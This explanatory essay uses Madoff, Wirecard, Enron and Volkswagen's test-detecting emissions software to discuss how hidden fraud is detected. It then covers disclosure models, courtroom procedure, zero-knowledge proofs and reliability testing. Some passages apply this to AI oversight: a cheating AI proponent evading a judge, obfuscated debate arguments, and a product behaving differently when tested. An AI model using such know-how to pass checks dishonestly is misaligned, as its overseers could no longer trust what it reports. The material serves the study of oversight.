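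A scare would end the fraud sooner. Suppose that early in year nine, a stock market crash leads clients to ask for half their money, £110 million, and nobody makes a new deposit. The manager is £12 million short of what they ask for. The total missing from the accounts is no bigger than it was the day before, but now any client with an unpaid request can show a judge that something is wrong.

An unpaid request does not prove fraud, though, because an honest fund that had put its clients' money into office buildings might also be unable to raise £110 million in a week. But when a fund fails, a court usually puts an outsider in charge of its records. That person would find the honest fund's buildings but none of the assets listed in the other fund's statements.

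A critic who could see the bank balance could prove the fraud without waiting for the collapse, because by the end of year one the account already holds £10 million less than the manager reports. But the manager controls access to that evidence.

### Profits that stayed with a trustee

Wirecard, a German company based near Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites. It joined the DAX, an index of Germany's leading listed companies, in September 2018, and at one point its market value exceeded Deutsche Bank's. Its reported cash rose from €185 million in 2010 to €2.72 billion in 2018, according to ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), the European Union markets regulator's review of how German supervisors had handled the case.

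Wirecard said it had no licence of its own to handle card payments for merchants outside the EU. It therefore referred customers there to partner companies, the largest of which were in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Wirecard recorded the customers' fees as revenue and the partners' commissions as a cost. It also promised to cover the partners' losses from reversed payments and fines. As security for that promise, a trustee supposedly held much of the money the partners owed Wirecard, and Wirecard counted this money as cash.

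This arrangement was well suited to hiding a fraud. Wirecard could report growing profits for years without the money ever reaching its own accounts, and nobody expected it to spend money that was held as security.

### What the reporters could find

The Financial Times began a series of articles about Wirecard's accounting in April 2015. Its early evidence, like Markopolos's about Madoff, consisted of figures that did not fit together. Some debts in the group's accounts seemed to be missing from those of its subsidiaries. Later that year, Wirecard agreed to pay about €340 million for a group of Indian payment businesses whose key assets had been valued at €46 million a year earlier. In 2018, the newspaper reported that a fund in Mauritius had bought the main Indian company for $37 million. Six weeks later, the fund sold it to Wirecard for $326 million in a package that included a loss-making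 chain of currency exchange kiosks.

The reporters suspected "round-tripping", in which a company sends money to a third party that uses it to buy the company's own goods or services, making the payments look like real sales. But a high price could also mean that the company had made a bad purchase, and the reporters could not establish who ultimately owned the Mauritius fund.

The evidence against Wirecard was much stronger from January 2019 because it came from inside the company. Whistleblowers supplied a Singapore law firm's preliminary report, which described forged and backdated documents at Wirecard's business there. Internal spreadsheets showed that three partners had contributed €290 million of Wirecard's 2016 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or 95% of the group's total. Reporters visited partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines and found that they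 were tiny or did not exist.

The newspaper also contacted 34 businesses named in the documents as customers of the Dubai partner. Eight had closed before the period in which Wirecard recorded sales to them, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels, each covering hundreds of real merchants. The reporters could not disprove this because they did not have the list of merchants.

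Inside information seems to matter in other cases too. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection depended more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the SEC, and that people with access to information were significantly more likely to become whistleblowers.

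### The regulator investigates the critics

In Germany, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) examined company accounts first, and the financial regulator, BaFin, could take over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work.

In February 2016, Zatarra, a firm that had never published research before, accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering. BaFin opened an investigation into market participants it suspected of using the report to profit from short positions. FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, and a whistleblower sent it further allegations that September. In December, FREP concluded that there were no signs of incorrect accounting.

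The events of early 2019 followed a similar pattern:

- **30 January:** The Financial Times published its first article about forged contracts in Singapore.
- **1 February:** BaFin began investigating a suspected attack on Wirecard by short sellers.
- **15 February:** BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018.
- **18 February:** BaFin banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months. ESMA gave the ban a positive opinion.
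- **10 April:** BaFin filed a criminal complaint against market participants and two journalists on suspicion of market manipulation.
- **25 April:** Wirecard published its 2018 accounts, which its auditor, EY, had approved without reservation.

BaFin had some reason to be suspicious, because short sellers profit from a damaging story whether or not it is true. But finding out who had profited from the articles could not show whether they were accurate. The ban also made it harder for new short sellers to profit from exposing Wirecard.

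BaFin asked for the accounts to be checked, but the examination did not initially cover the main allegation. The Financial Times questioned in March 2019 whether the partner business was real, and FREP and BaFin did not extend the examination to that business until October, which ESMA considers too late.

The supervisors also faced a legal obstacle. They had to notify prosecutors if they suspected a crime, but both thought a notification required strong evidence. ESMA found that they may not have had the power to demand the information they needed from auditors and others. The SEC had no such obstacle in the Madoff case.

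### An audit that could not reach a conclusion

In October 2019, Wirecard appointed the accounting firm KPMG to investigate the allegations, and FREP decided to wait for the results. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) came out six months later. On the partner business from 2016 to 2018, KPMG could say neither that the revenues existed nor that they did not. The main gaps were as follows:

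| What KPMG tried to verify | What it received | What it could not get |
|---|---|---|
| About €1 billion paid to the trustee | The trustee's confirmations of the balances | Statements or confirmations from the bank holding the money |
| Card payments handled by the partners | The partners' summaries and screenshots | The original payment data and the partners' contracts with customers |
| The 34 named customers | Wirecard's explanation that the names were labels | The real names for those years |
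| Money that had supposedly moved to a new trustee | Scanned confirmations from two banks, addressed to EY | Confirmations sent directly to KPMG by the banks' head offices or other neutral departments |

The original trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019 and, according to Wirecard, no longer answered its requests. KPMG used bank statements to verify €85 million in payments from two partners, but the statements came from Wirecard Bank, which Wirecard owned. Wirecard delivered some documents months late, almost all as electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate.

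KPMG found no difference between the trust balances in Wirecard's books and those the trustee had confirmed. This proved very little, because Wirecard's accountants had taken the figures in the books from the trustee's confirmations, so the two would match whether or not the money existed.

KPMG also received more than 200 million payment records for December 2019. Their totals differed from the partners' statements by at most 0.017%, and KPMG had so far found no significant reason to doubt the data. But this comparison could show only that the two were consistent. KPMG still planned to ask merchants whether the payments had taken place and to look for the money in the trust accounts.

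Wirecard (2020) announced on 28 April that KPMG's investigation had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) went further and claimed that the partner revenues had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. The first claim left out that KPMG had found so little because it had not seen the records most likely to settle the matter.

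EY had warned Wirecard about this. It saw a draft the day before publication and pointed out that KPMG could not account for about half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its operating profit, according to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*, citing the Financial Times. BaFin opened an investigation into Wirecard's announcements on 29 April, but in May it twice concluded that it had no substantial doubts about FREP's examination of the accounts. It filed a criminal complaint in June.

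### Nine days in June

On 16 June 2020, EY told Wirecard that the banks supposedly holding the trust money had called the confirmations forgeries. The confirmations covered €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet. On 22 June, Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. On 29 June, it told the supervisors that it could not say which of the information it had given them was still reliable.

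Madoff's scheme ended when he ran short of cash, but at Wirecard the proof came before the insolvency. The decisive evidence was the banks' statement that they did not hold the money. Nobody needed to understand card payments to ask them about it, but a bank would not normally discuss a client's balance with a journalist or a short seller.

The banks' answer showed that the money was missing, but not who had known about it. Prosecutors accuse Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two other former managers of taking part in an organised fraud that inflated the company's revenue and profits for years. Braun denies this. He claims that the partner business was real and that, without his knowledge, a group around another executive, Jan Marsalek, diverted the profits. Marsalek has been a fugitive since the collapse.

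The trial opened in Munich in December 2022. Oliver Bellenhaus, one of Braun's co-defendants, is the prosecution's main witness and has confirmed the central charges. In September 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug* reported that the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, had found no sign that the partner business existed and had called Braun's account speculation. Födisch also warned that the court could confiscate almost €39 million from Braun if it convicts him.

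These remarks suggest that a conviction is likely, but the court has not yet ruled. After 298 days of hearings, it expects to hear the prosecution's closing arguments from 10 December 2026 and give its judgment on 14 January 2027, according to Boursorama's *Scandale Wirecard*.

### When a critic can only ask how the money is made

Critics of Enron, an American energy company, had much less evidence than the Financial Times had in 2019. In March 2001, the journalist Bethany McLean asked in Fortune how Enron made its money, because neither she nor many of the analysts who followed the company could work it out from the accounts. She suggested that the shares were overpriced but did not accuse anyone of fraud.

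McLean's objection to Enron was weaker than Markopolos's objection to Madoff. Markopolos could explain why Madoff's strategy could not produce the reported returns, while McLean could only say that Enron's accounts did not explain its profits. A company can answer that its business is complicated or that more detail would help its competitors, and an honest company might give the same answers.

In October 2001, Enron acknowledged that the SEC was looking into possible conflicts of interest in partnerships connected with the company. In late November, credit rating agencies downgraded its debt to junk, which allowed lenders to demand early repayment of billions of dollars. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

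### Estimating the frauds that nobody finds

Madoff, Wirecard and Enron are famous because they collapsed. Undiscovered frauds are missing from the record, and some may never collapse. For example, a company that overstates its profits in one bad year might earn enough later to make up the difference.

Enron's failure gave researchers a way to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms and soon went out of business. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen in 2001, and they had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look for problems Andersen might have missed, and journalists and short sellers were looking too.

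Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared these companies with those that had used other auditors. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. Let *F* be the share of companies committing fraud, *d* the share of frauds that come to light under ordinary scrutiny, and *D* the share that come to light among former Andersen clients. If *F* is the same in both groups, it cancels out:

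exposed frauds among other companies ÷ exposed frauds among Andersen clients = (*F* × *d*) ÷ (*F* × *D*) = *d* ÷ *D*.

The researchers then assume that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, so *D* = 1 and the ratio equals *d*. Suppose each group has 1,000 companies, and 100 frauds come to light among Andersen's clients and 33 among the others. They would then estimate that ordinary scrutiny catches 33% of frauds.

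If the extra scrutiny caught only 80% of the frauds, there were 125 in each group and ordinary scrutiny caught 26% of them. So when this assumption is wrong, the method overstates the share of frauds that come to light and understates how many stay hidden.

Dyck and colleagues used four measures of misconduct and got detection rates from 29% to 52%. Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%, so about two in three frauds go undetected. They also estimate that 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

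The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. The researchers checked this for 1998 to 2000 with eight measures, including known frauds and accounting patterns associated with manipulation, and found no evidence that Andersen's clients were worse. The clients did have more debt and came from a different mix of industries, and the researchers took both differences into account.

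The contrast between the groups may be too small because around a quarter of former Andersen clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm, and because scrutiny of all companies increased after Enron. Both would lead the researchers to underestimate hidden fraud, so they describe their figure as a lower bound.

I think "lower bound" is a little too strong, because some of the additional cases may not have been real frauds. A nervous new auditor might have insisted on correcting defensible accounts, and lawyers might have been quicker to sue Andersen's former clients. Either would make hidden fraud look more common than it was. The researchers' measure of frauds detected by auditors excludes lawsuits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, which should remove some of the weak cases.

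"Fraud" is also a loose term here, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. The securities lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court established that anyone had intended to deceive. The study covers only American companies around the turn of the century with more than $750 million in assets, so its figures may not apply to smaller companies, other countries or the present.

### The accused companies that were sound

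The record also leaves out most of the critics who were wrong. Suppose critics accuse 100 companies of fraud, 30 of them are guilty, and 10 of the guilty companies collapse. Someone who later reads about the 10 collapses will find that the critics were right every time, although they were wrong about 70 of the 100 companies.

Knowing how a case ended also makes the earlier warnings look clearer than they were. ESMA's reviewers say they tried to disregard what they had since learned about Wirecard and challenged one another on this, but it is hard to know how well they succeeded.

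In April 2019, an outsider could still reasonably have doubted the allegations. FREP had examined an earlier set of accounts and found nothing wrong, and EY had just approved the latest ones. Wirecard had also announced that the Singapore law firm's completed investigation required a correction of only €1.5 million to its 2017 revenue of about €1.5 billion.

To find out how often such allegations are wrong, researchers would have to record them as critics make them and then follow every accused company, including those that never collapse. Even then, if two-thirds of frauds go undetected, they could not be sure whether a company still trading ten years after an accusation was sound or was a fraud nobody had found yet.

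## What changes when the judge can demand evidence from the accused?

Wirecard's critics could not make the company hand over its payment data, and even KPMG, which Wirecard had hired, did not get everything it asked for. A judge with the power to demand records might have obtained more. Even without that power, a judge can sometimes learn a lot, because an accused party that could clear itself has good reason to do so, which makes its silence evidence against it.

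Economists analyse this question with models of hard evidence, which is evidence that the judge can verify and that nobody can produce for a false claim. In the standard version, a party can conceal the evidence but cannot forge it. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) starts from this version.

### When everyone knows that the evidence exists

Suppose an inspector gives ten building contractors ten different safety scores, from 1 to 10, on unforgeable certificates. A client asks each contractor for its certificate, and each may refuse. If all ten refused, the client would expect an average score of 5.5, so the contractors with 6 or more gain by showing theirs. The other five average 3, so those with 4 and 5 now gain by showing theirs. The contractor with 3 follows, and then the one with 2. Only the contractor with 1 stays silent, and the client can work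 out its score.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. Unravelling works only if the client knows that every contractor has a certificate and treats a refusal with suspicion. A client who assumes that silent contractors are average lets the five worst hide their scores. The contractors also have to think ahead, since the one with a score of 2 must follow four rounds of reasoning to see that silence will hurt it. *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) studies how unravelling depends on how far ahead people reason.

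### When the accused may have nothing to show

In 1985, Ronald Dye analysed what happens when the judge cannot tell whether a silent party has any evidence. Suppose the quality of each party's work is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party has a 30% chance of having no evidence about it. Every party wants the judge's estimate of its work to be as high as possible. Parties with good evidence show it, and those whose quality is below some threshold *t* stay silent. The silent parties are then a mixture:

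- Parties without evidence make up 0.3 of the total, and their average quality is 0.5.
- Parties hiding evidence make up 0.7*t* of the total, and their average quality is *t*/2.

The judge's best estimate for a silent party is the average quality of this mixture. A party exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so the estimate must equal *t*:

*t* = (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7*t* × *t*/2) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*t*).

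This simplifies to 0.35*t*² + 0.3*t* − 0.15 = 0, and the positive solution is about 0.354, so every party with evidence that its quality is below about 0.35 stays silent. The judge estimates the same quality for all silent parties, which is twice the average for those hiding evidence and well below the average for those who have none.

If *p* is the chance of having no evidence, the same steps give *t* = √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*):

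| Chance of having no evidence | Judge's estimate for a silent party | Share of silent parties hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 30% | 0.35 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0% |

If there is even a 1% chance that a record is missing, the worst 9% of parties with evidence can keep it hidden. A guilty party therefore gains a lot from any plausible story about lost files or an unresponsive trustee.

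A power to search reduces this gain. If each party has a 30% chance of having no evidence and the judge never searches, about 25% of all parties hide evidence successfully. Suppose instead that the judge searches every silent party and finds existing evidence half the time. More parties risk staying silent, because a search that finds nothing makes them look more innocent, and the quality threshold below which they hide evidence rises to 0.40. But only 14% of all parties hide it successfully. If the judge also treats anyone caught hiding evidence as having a quality of zero, the threshold falls to 0.21 and only 7% succeed. Honest parties with no evidence benefit too, since the judge's estimate of their quality rises from 0.35 to 0.42. None of this happens if the judge leaves the power unused, as the SEC did with Madoff.

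### Questioning a party that may be holding something back

A judge who cannot search can still let the critic question the accused. Fluet and Lanzi model a dispute in which one side has shown the court a favourable piece of evidence and may be concealing a decisive unfavourable one. Its opponent cross-examines it, choosing the questions most likely to make it look dishonest, and some honest witnesses will fail this test.

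In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 plaintiffs each present one favourable document. Of these, 80 deserve to win and 20 are hiding a document that would defeat them. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all 100 and makes 20 mistakes. Now suppose 16 of the 20 dishonest plaintiffs and 16 of the 80 honest ones falter under cross-examination. Half of those who falter are dishonest, which is just enough for the court to rule against them. The court still makes 20 mistakes, because four dishonest plaintiffs win and 16 honest ones lose.

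Fluet and Lanzi find the same pattern in their model. For a given amount of evidence, cross-examination alone shifts errors from one side to the other without reducing them. It also makes parties less willing to spend money on finding evidence, since a party that finds some may lose anyway. As a result, the court makes more errors overall.

The result improves if the witness's own lawyer can then ask questions to repair the damage. In the example, this might allow 12 of the honest plaintiffs who failed to win, along with six of the dishonest ones. Ten dishonest plaintiffs would then win and four honest ones would lose, making 14 mistakes in all. Parties still have less reason to look for evidence than they would without cross-examination, so whether the court does better overall depends on whether the benefit of the questioning outweighs that loss.

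### Waiting for the parties or investigating

In an adversarial procedure, the parties gather the evidence and the judge decides from what they present, while in an inquisitorial procedure the judge investigates. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two in a model where the judge is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The adversarial procedure was strictly better in this model because the judge can choose which side has to prove its case, and so can learn something even when the contest seems inconclusive.

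The tenant's dispute over the heating bill can illustrate this. Suppose the bill is equally likely to be padded or correct, and a meter record would settle the matter. The landlord has a 90% chance of having the record and the tenant has a separate 20% chance, perhaps from an old photograph. Each side shows the record only if it helps. If the bill is padded, no record appears 80% of the time. If the bill is correct, no record appears 10% of the time. So when neither side produces one, the probability that the landlord padded the bill is

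0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%.

A judge who finds for the tenant whenever no record appears is wrong only if the bill is correct and the landlord has no record, which happens in 5% of all cases. A judge who investigates alone, with a 55% chance of finding the record (the average of the two sides' chances), has to guess the rest of the time and is wrong in 22.5% of cases. In this example, the adversarial procedure does better only because the parties differ in their chances of having the record. If each had a 55% chance, the two procedures would do equally well.

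Laboratory results are less favourable to the adversarial procedure. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block et al., 2000) reports a series of experiments run over several years. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled all the evidence and a referee only listened until it was time to decide. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the questioning and the parties were only witnesses. The experiments measured how often the hidden facts came out and how accurate the decisions were.

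The better procedure depended on what the opponent knew. When only the party who deserved to lose ("Mr. Wrong") had the damaging information, the inquisitorial version did better on both measures. When the other party ("Mr. Right") had a clue about it, the adversarial version did better. This suggests that letting a critic steer the questions helps the judge a lot when the critic, like Markopolos, has good reason to suspect particular claims, and much less when the critic has no idea what the accused is hiding.

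Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, looked at cases in which the decisive facts never came out. The people deciding these cases did not reason about the parties' silence as Shin's model assumes. Those under the adversarial procedure were also more inclined to split the money equally. In the version Block and Parker published in 2004, decisions in these cases were more accurate under the inquisitorial procedure.

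This makes the power to demand evidence more valuable than it might seem from Shin's argument. In the heating dispute, a judge who could force both sides to hand over the record would have to guess only if neither had it, and would be wrong in 4% of cases. That is one percentage point better than a judge who lacks the power but draws the right conclusion from the landlord's silence. But a judge who tosses a coin whenever no record appears is wrong in 22.5% of cases, so the power would eliminate most of that judge's errors.

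*Advocates* (Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, 1999) gives another reason for relying on opposing parties. Suppose an employer can reward an investigator only for the decision that results from the evidence. Evidence for one side changes the decision, but evidence for both sides cancels out, and the employer cannot tell this apart from a failure to search. If each search has a 60% chance of success, an investigator who searches for one side earns the reward 60% of the time. One who searches for both earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the extra work lowers the investigator's pay on average. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own side does well, would both have a reason to search.

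Advocates also distort what the judge sees. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that compares the most favourable evidence from each side, and a neutral investigator who averages all the evidence. If five repair quotes are £3,000, £4,000, £5,000, £6,000 and £12,000, the average is £6,000, but a court that sees only the lowest and highest might settle on £7,500. The parties in the model are better informed than the judge, so neither procedure is always better.

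*Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) considers parties who choose how to interpret the evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it does. In this model, the resulting decisions are biased.

### When the accused says that the evidence is secret

An accused party may admit that it has the evidence but refuse to show it on the grounds that it is a trade secret. Some parties really would rather lose a favourable verdict than reveal their secrets. Guilty parties can hide among them, just as, in Dye's model, they hide among parties that have no evidence. Madoff cited secrecy to keep a client's accountants out.

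A court can ask a neutral expert to inspect the evidence in private, but the accused has to trust the expert. Cryptographers have studied whether a party can prove its claim without showing the evidence to anyone. Such a proof is "zero knowledge" if the judge learns only that the claim is true.

For example, a woman has two balls, one red and one green, and wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that they differ without telling him which is red. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back and either swaps them or doesn't. When he shows them again, she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which is red.

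Under standard assumptions, cryptographers can construct such a proof for any calculation that the judge could check quickly if given the secret data. A fund manager could prove that a secret list of trades adds up to the profits reported to clients. But Madoff could have done this too, because invented trades can add up. The judge needs to know whether the trades took place, which someone has to check with an outside source.

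### What the zero-knowledge result rules out

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) asks whether zero-knowledge proofs can cover checks that depend on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. In one example, an AI system has designed a drug, and a possible business partner wants evidence that the drug works. The partner could test a sample, but could also analyse it to find the drug's structure, which is a trade secret.

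They prove that no method can provide this privacy for every check of this kind, even if the judge can spend much longer on the check than the original calculation took. The result also holds for a weaker form of privacy, in which the judge may learn parts of the secret but must not be able to recover all of it or find another secret that passes the same check.

The proof uses an artificial problem, which Chiesa and colleagues compare to drug discovery. Suppose there are 100 tests and 2¹⁰⁰ possible molecules, and each molecule has an independent 50% chance of passing each test. The proponent claims to know a molecule that passes all 100, but there is about a 37% chance that none exists.

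In that case, a cheat can pick any molecule, invent passing results for every test, and follow the honest proponent's instructions using those results. The judge receives the same messages that an honest proponent would send if the molecule had really passed. The judge can tell the difference only by testing the molecule, and cannot order the test without knowing which molecule it is.

For large problems of this form, the chances of rejecting an honest proponent, accepting a cheat and giving away a valid secret add up to more than 36%. If the first two are 1% each, the method must give away a valid secret more than 34% of the time.

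Adding a critic does not solve the problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the proponent knows it, Chiesa and colleagues treat the critic and the judge as a single, better-equipped judge, and the same proof applies. They require only that an honest critic and an honest judge cannot recover the secret by pooling what they have seen, but even this is impossible in general.

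The theorem does not show that every confidential check must leak. Similar molecules often behave alike, so real test results are not independent coin tosses, and a particular check might have structure that allows a private proof.

### Signed answers from a trusted source

Chiesa and colleagues also show how to avoid the impossibility. The outside source digitally signs each question and answer together. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the source can create it. The laboratory tests the molecule and signs the results. The proponent keeps the signed record private and gives the judge a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a molecule and a set of validly signed results that together pass the check.

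The judge no longer has to contact the laboratory about the molecule, and the proof is much quicker to check than the full calculation. In the published construction, a cheat might survive a single session about three-quarters of the time, so the two sides repeat it. The chance of surviving 128 sessions is around one in ten quadrillion.

The method relies on a standard cryptographic function that condenses data into a short code, so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same code. Trusting the laboratory that supplies the results is a more demanding assumption. The molecule is hidden from the judge, but the laboratory sees it. The laboratory must also sign only genuine results and keep the questions and its signing key private.

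A judge who can demand evidence from the accused needs neither an honest critic nor an argument that can tolerate errors. For a fund like Madoff's, the central depository could sign a record of the shares it held for the fund, and the fund could prove that its client statements matched that record without revealing its investments. The fund could then no longer use secrecy as an excuse. But if the judge is a regulator that can already ask the depository directly, the signature mainly adds privacy.

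### Evidence that nobody has

All of these methods depend on someone having the evidence. In an obfuscated argument, the proponent doesn't know where the error is either, so a judge could inspect all its files and question it at length without learning which of 1,024 subclaims is false. The judge also learns nothing from its silence, because an honest proponent with a correct argument would have no error to point to. This case matches the last row of the table, where nobody has any evidence and the judge's estimate for a silent party is the average for everyone.

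Signed answers would expose the error only if the source examined every subclaim. A patient expert could examine 1,024 subclaims, but not the trillion in a forty-round argument.

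## Which flaws show only when a system fails in use?

Even a judge who can search everywhere cannot find evidence that does not exist yet, such as the cracks that the roofer in the first section warned would appear in the sealant after five winters.

The proponent will usually answer such a warning by pointing to tests the product passed. Those tests can be poor evidence if the failure is too rare to show up in them, if the product behaves differently when tested, or if they leave out the conditions that cause the failure.

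### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a company runs its new infusion pump, a machine that feeds drugs into a patient's vein, 100,000 times without a fault. An engineer who knows the design says that it will fail about once in a million uses. If the engineer is right, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 90%.

If a judge first thought it equally likely that the engineer was right and that the pump never fails, the tests should lower the engineer's chance of being right only slightly, from 50% to 48%. But the engineer still has no failure to show the judge, and would need about a million trials to expect one.

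The same formula gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves

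*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of up to 3%.

To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000, a tester needs 3/*n* to be no more than 1/100,000, so *n* must be about 300,000:

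| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

"Rule out" here means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test programme in twenty would have no failures. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total to support the same limit of 1 in 100,000. The trials also have to resemble real use. Running the pump 300,000 times with the same drug at the same speed shows very little about other drugs and speeds.

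### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement most often quoted for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

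In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system that should fail in no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the system met the target would take three times as long, with no failures during the test.

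Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no other information should expect. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, they put the chance that it runs for another *t* hours at

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is only 50%. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure needs to have watched a billion already, or to have strong independent reasons for confidence.

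One way developers try to supply such reasons is to remove bugs and predict from the improvement how reliable the program has become. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, failures fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for aircraft, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain are harder and harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Every fix can also introduce a new bug.

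Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that most of the versions agree on. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran each of 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent ones would have.

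Testing also cannot establish that two highly reliable versions are independent. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of tests would probably show no joint failures. Developers who then concluded that the versions were independent would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

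A company's good track record gives only a little assurance about its next product. If its methods have produced ten products that met the standard, and nothing else is known about those methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next product will meet it too. Mathematical proofs can rule out many errors, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

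A laboratory can freeze and thaw the roofer's sealant repeatedly to imitate five winters in a week, because more stress brings the crack sooner. Programmers mostly lack this option, because software usually fails on a specific combination of inputs, and stressing it more does not reliably produce that combination sooner. Faster testing does help with slow systems. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli estimate that about 1.3 years of testing would be enough. Flight control software handles at least ten inputs a second, so testers cannot save time this way.

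These limits are on what a judge can know in advance, and a system may well be as reliable as its makers claim. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew this from running many switches for a long time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, still acknowledged that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

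### Volkswagen's two modes

More trials do not help if the product can detect a test. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, were about to take effect. According to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, whose facts Volkswagen accepted as true, supervisors realised they could not build an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough customers, so their engineers wrote software to cheat the official test.

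Regulators ran the emissions test on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. When Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern, the car controlled its emissions well enough to pass. At other times, the software greatly reduced the controls. Some engineers objected, but in November 2006 a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. Volkswagen sold cars with the software from the 2009 model year.

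A regulator could have repeated the laboratory test 300,000 times without learning anything about emissions on the road. The discrepancy came to light when researchers at West Virginia University changed the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned them to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on public roads with portable instruments. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides:

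| Car | On five road routes | On the rollers in California |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | Within the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Within the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except in hilly country (about 10 times) | Not tested |

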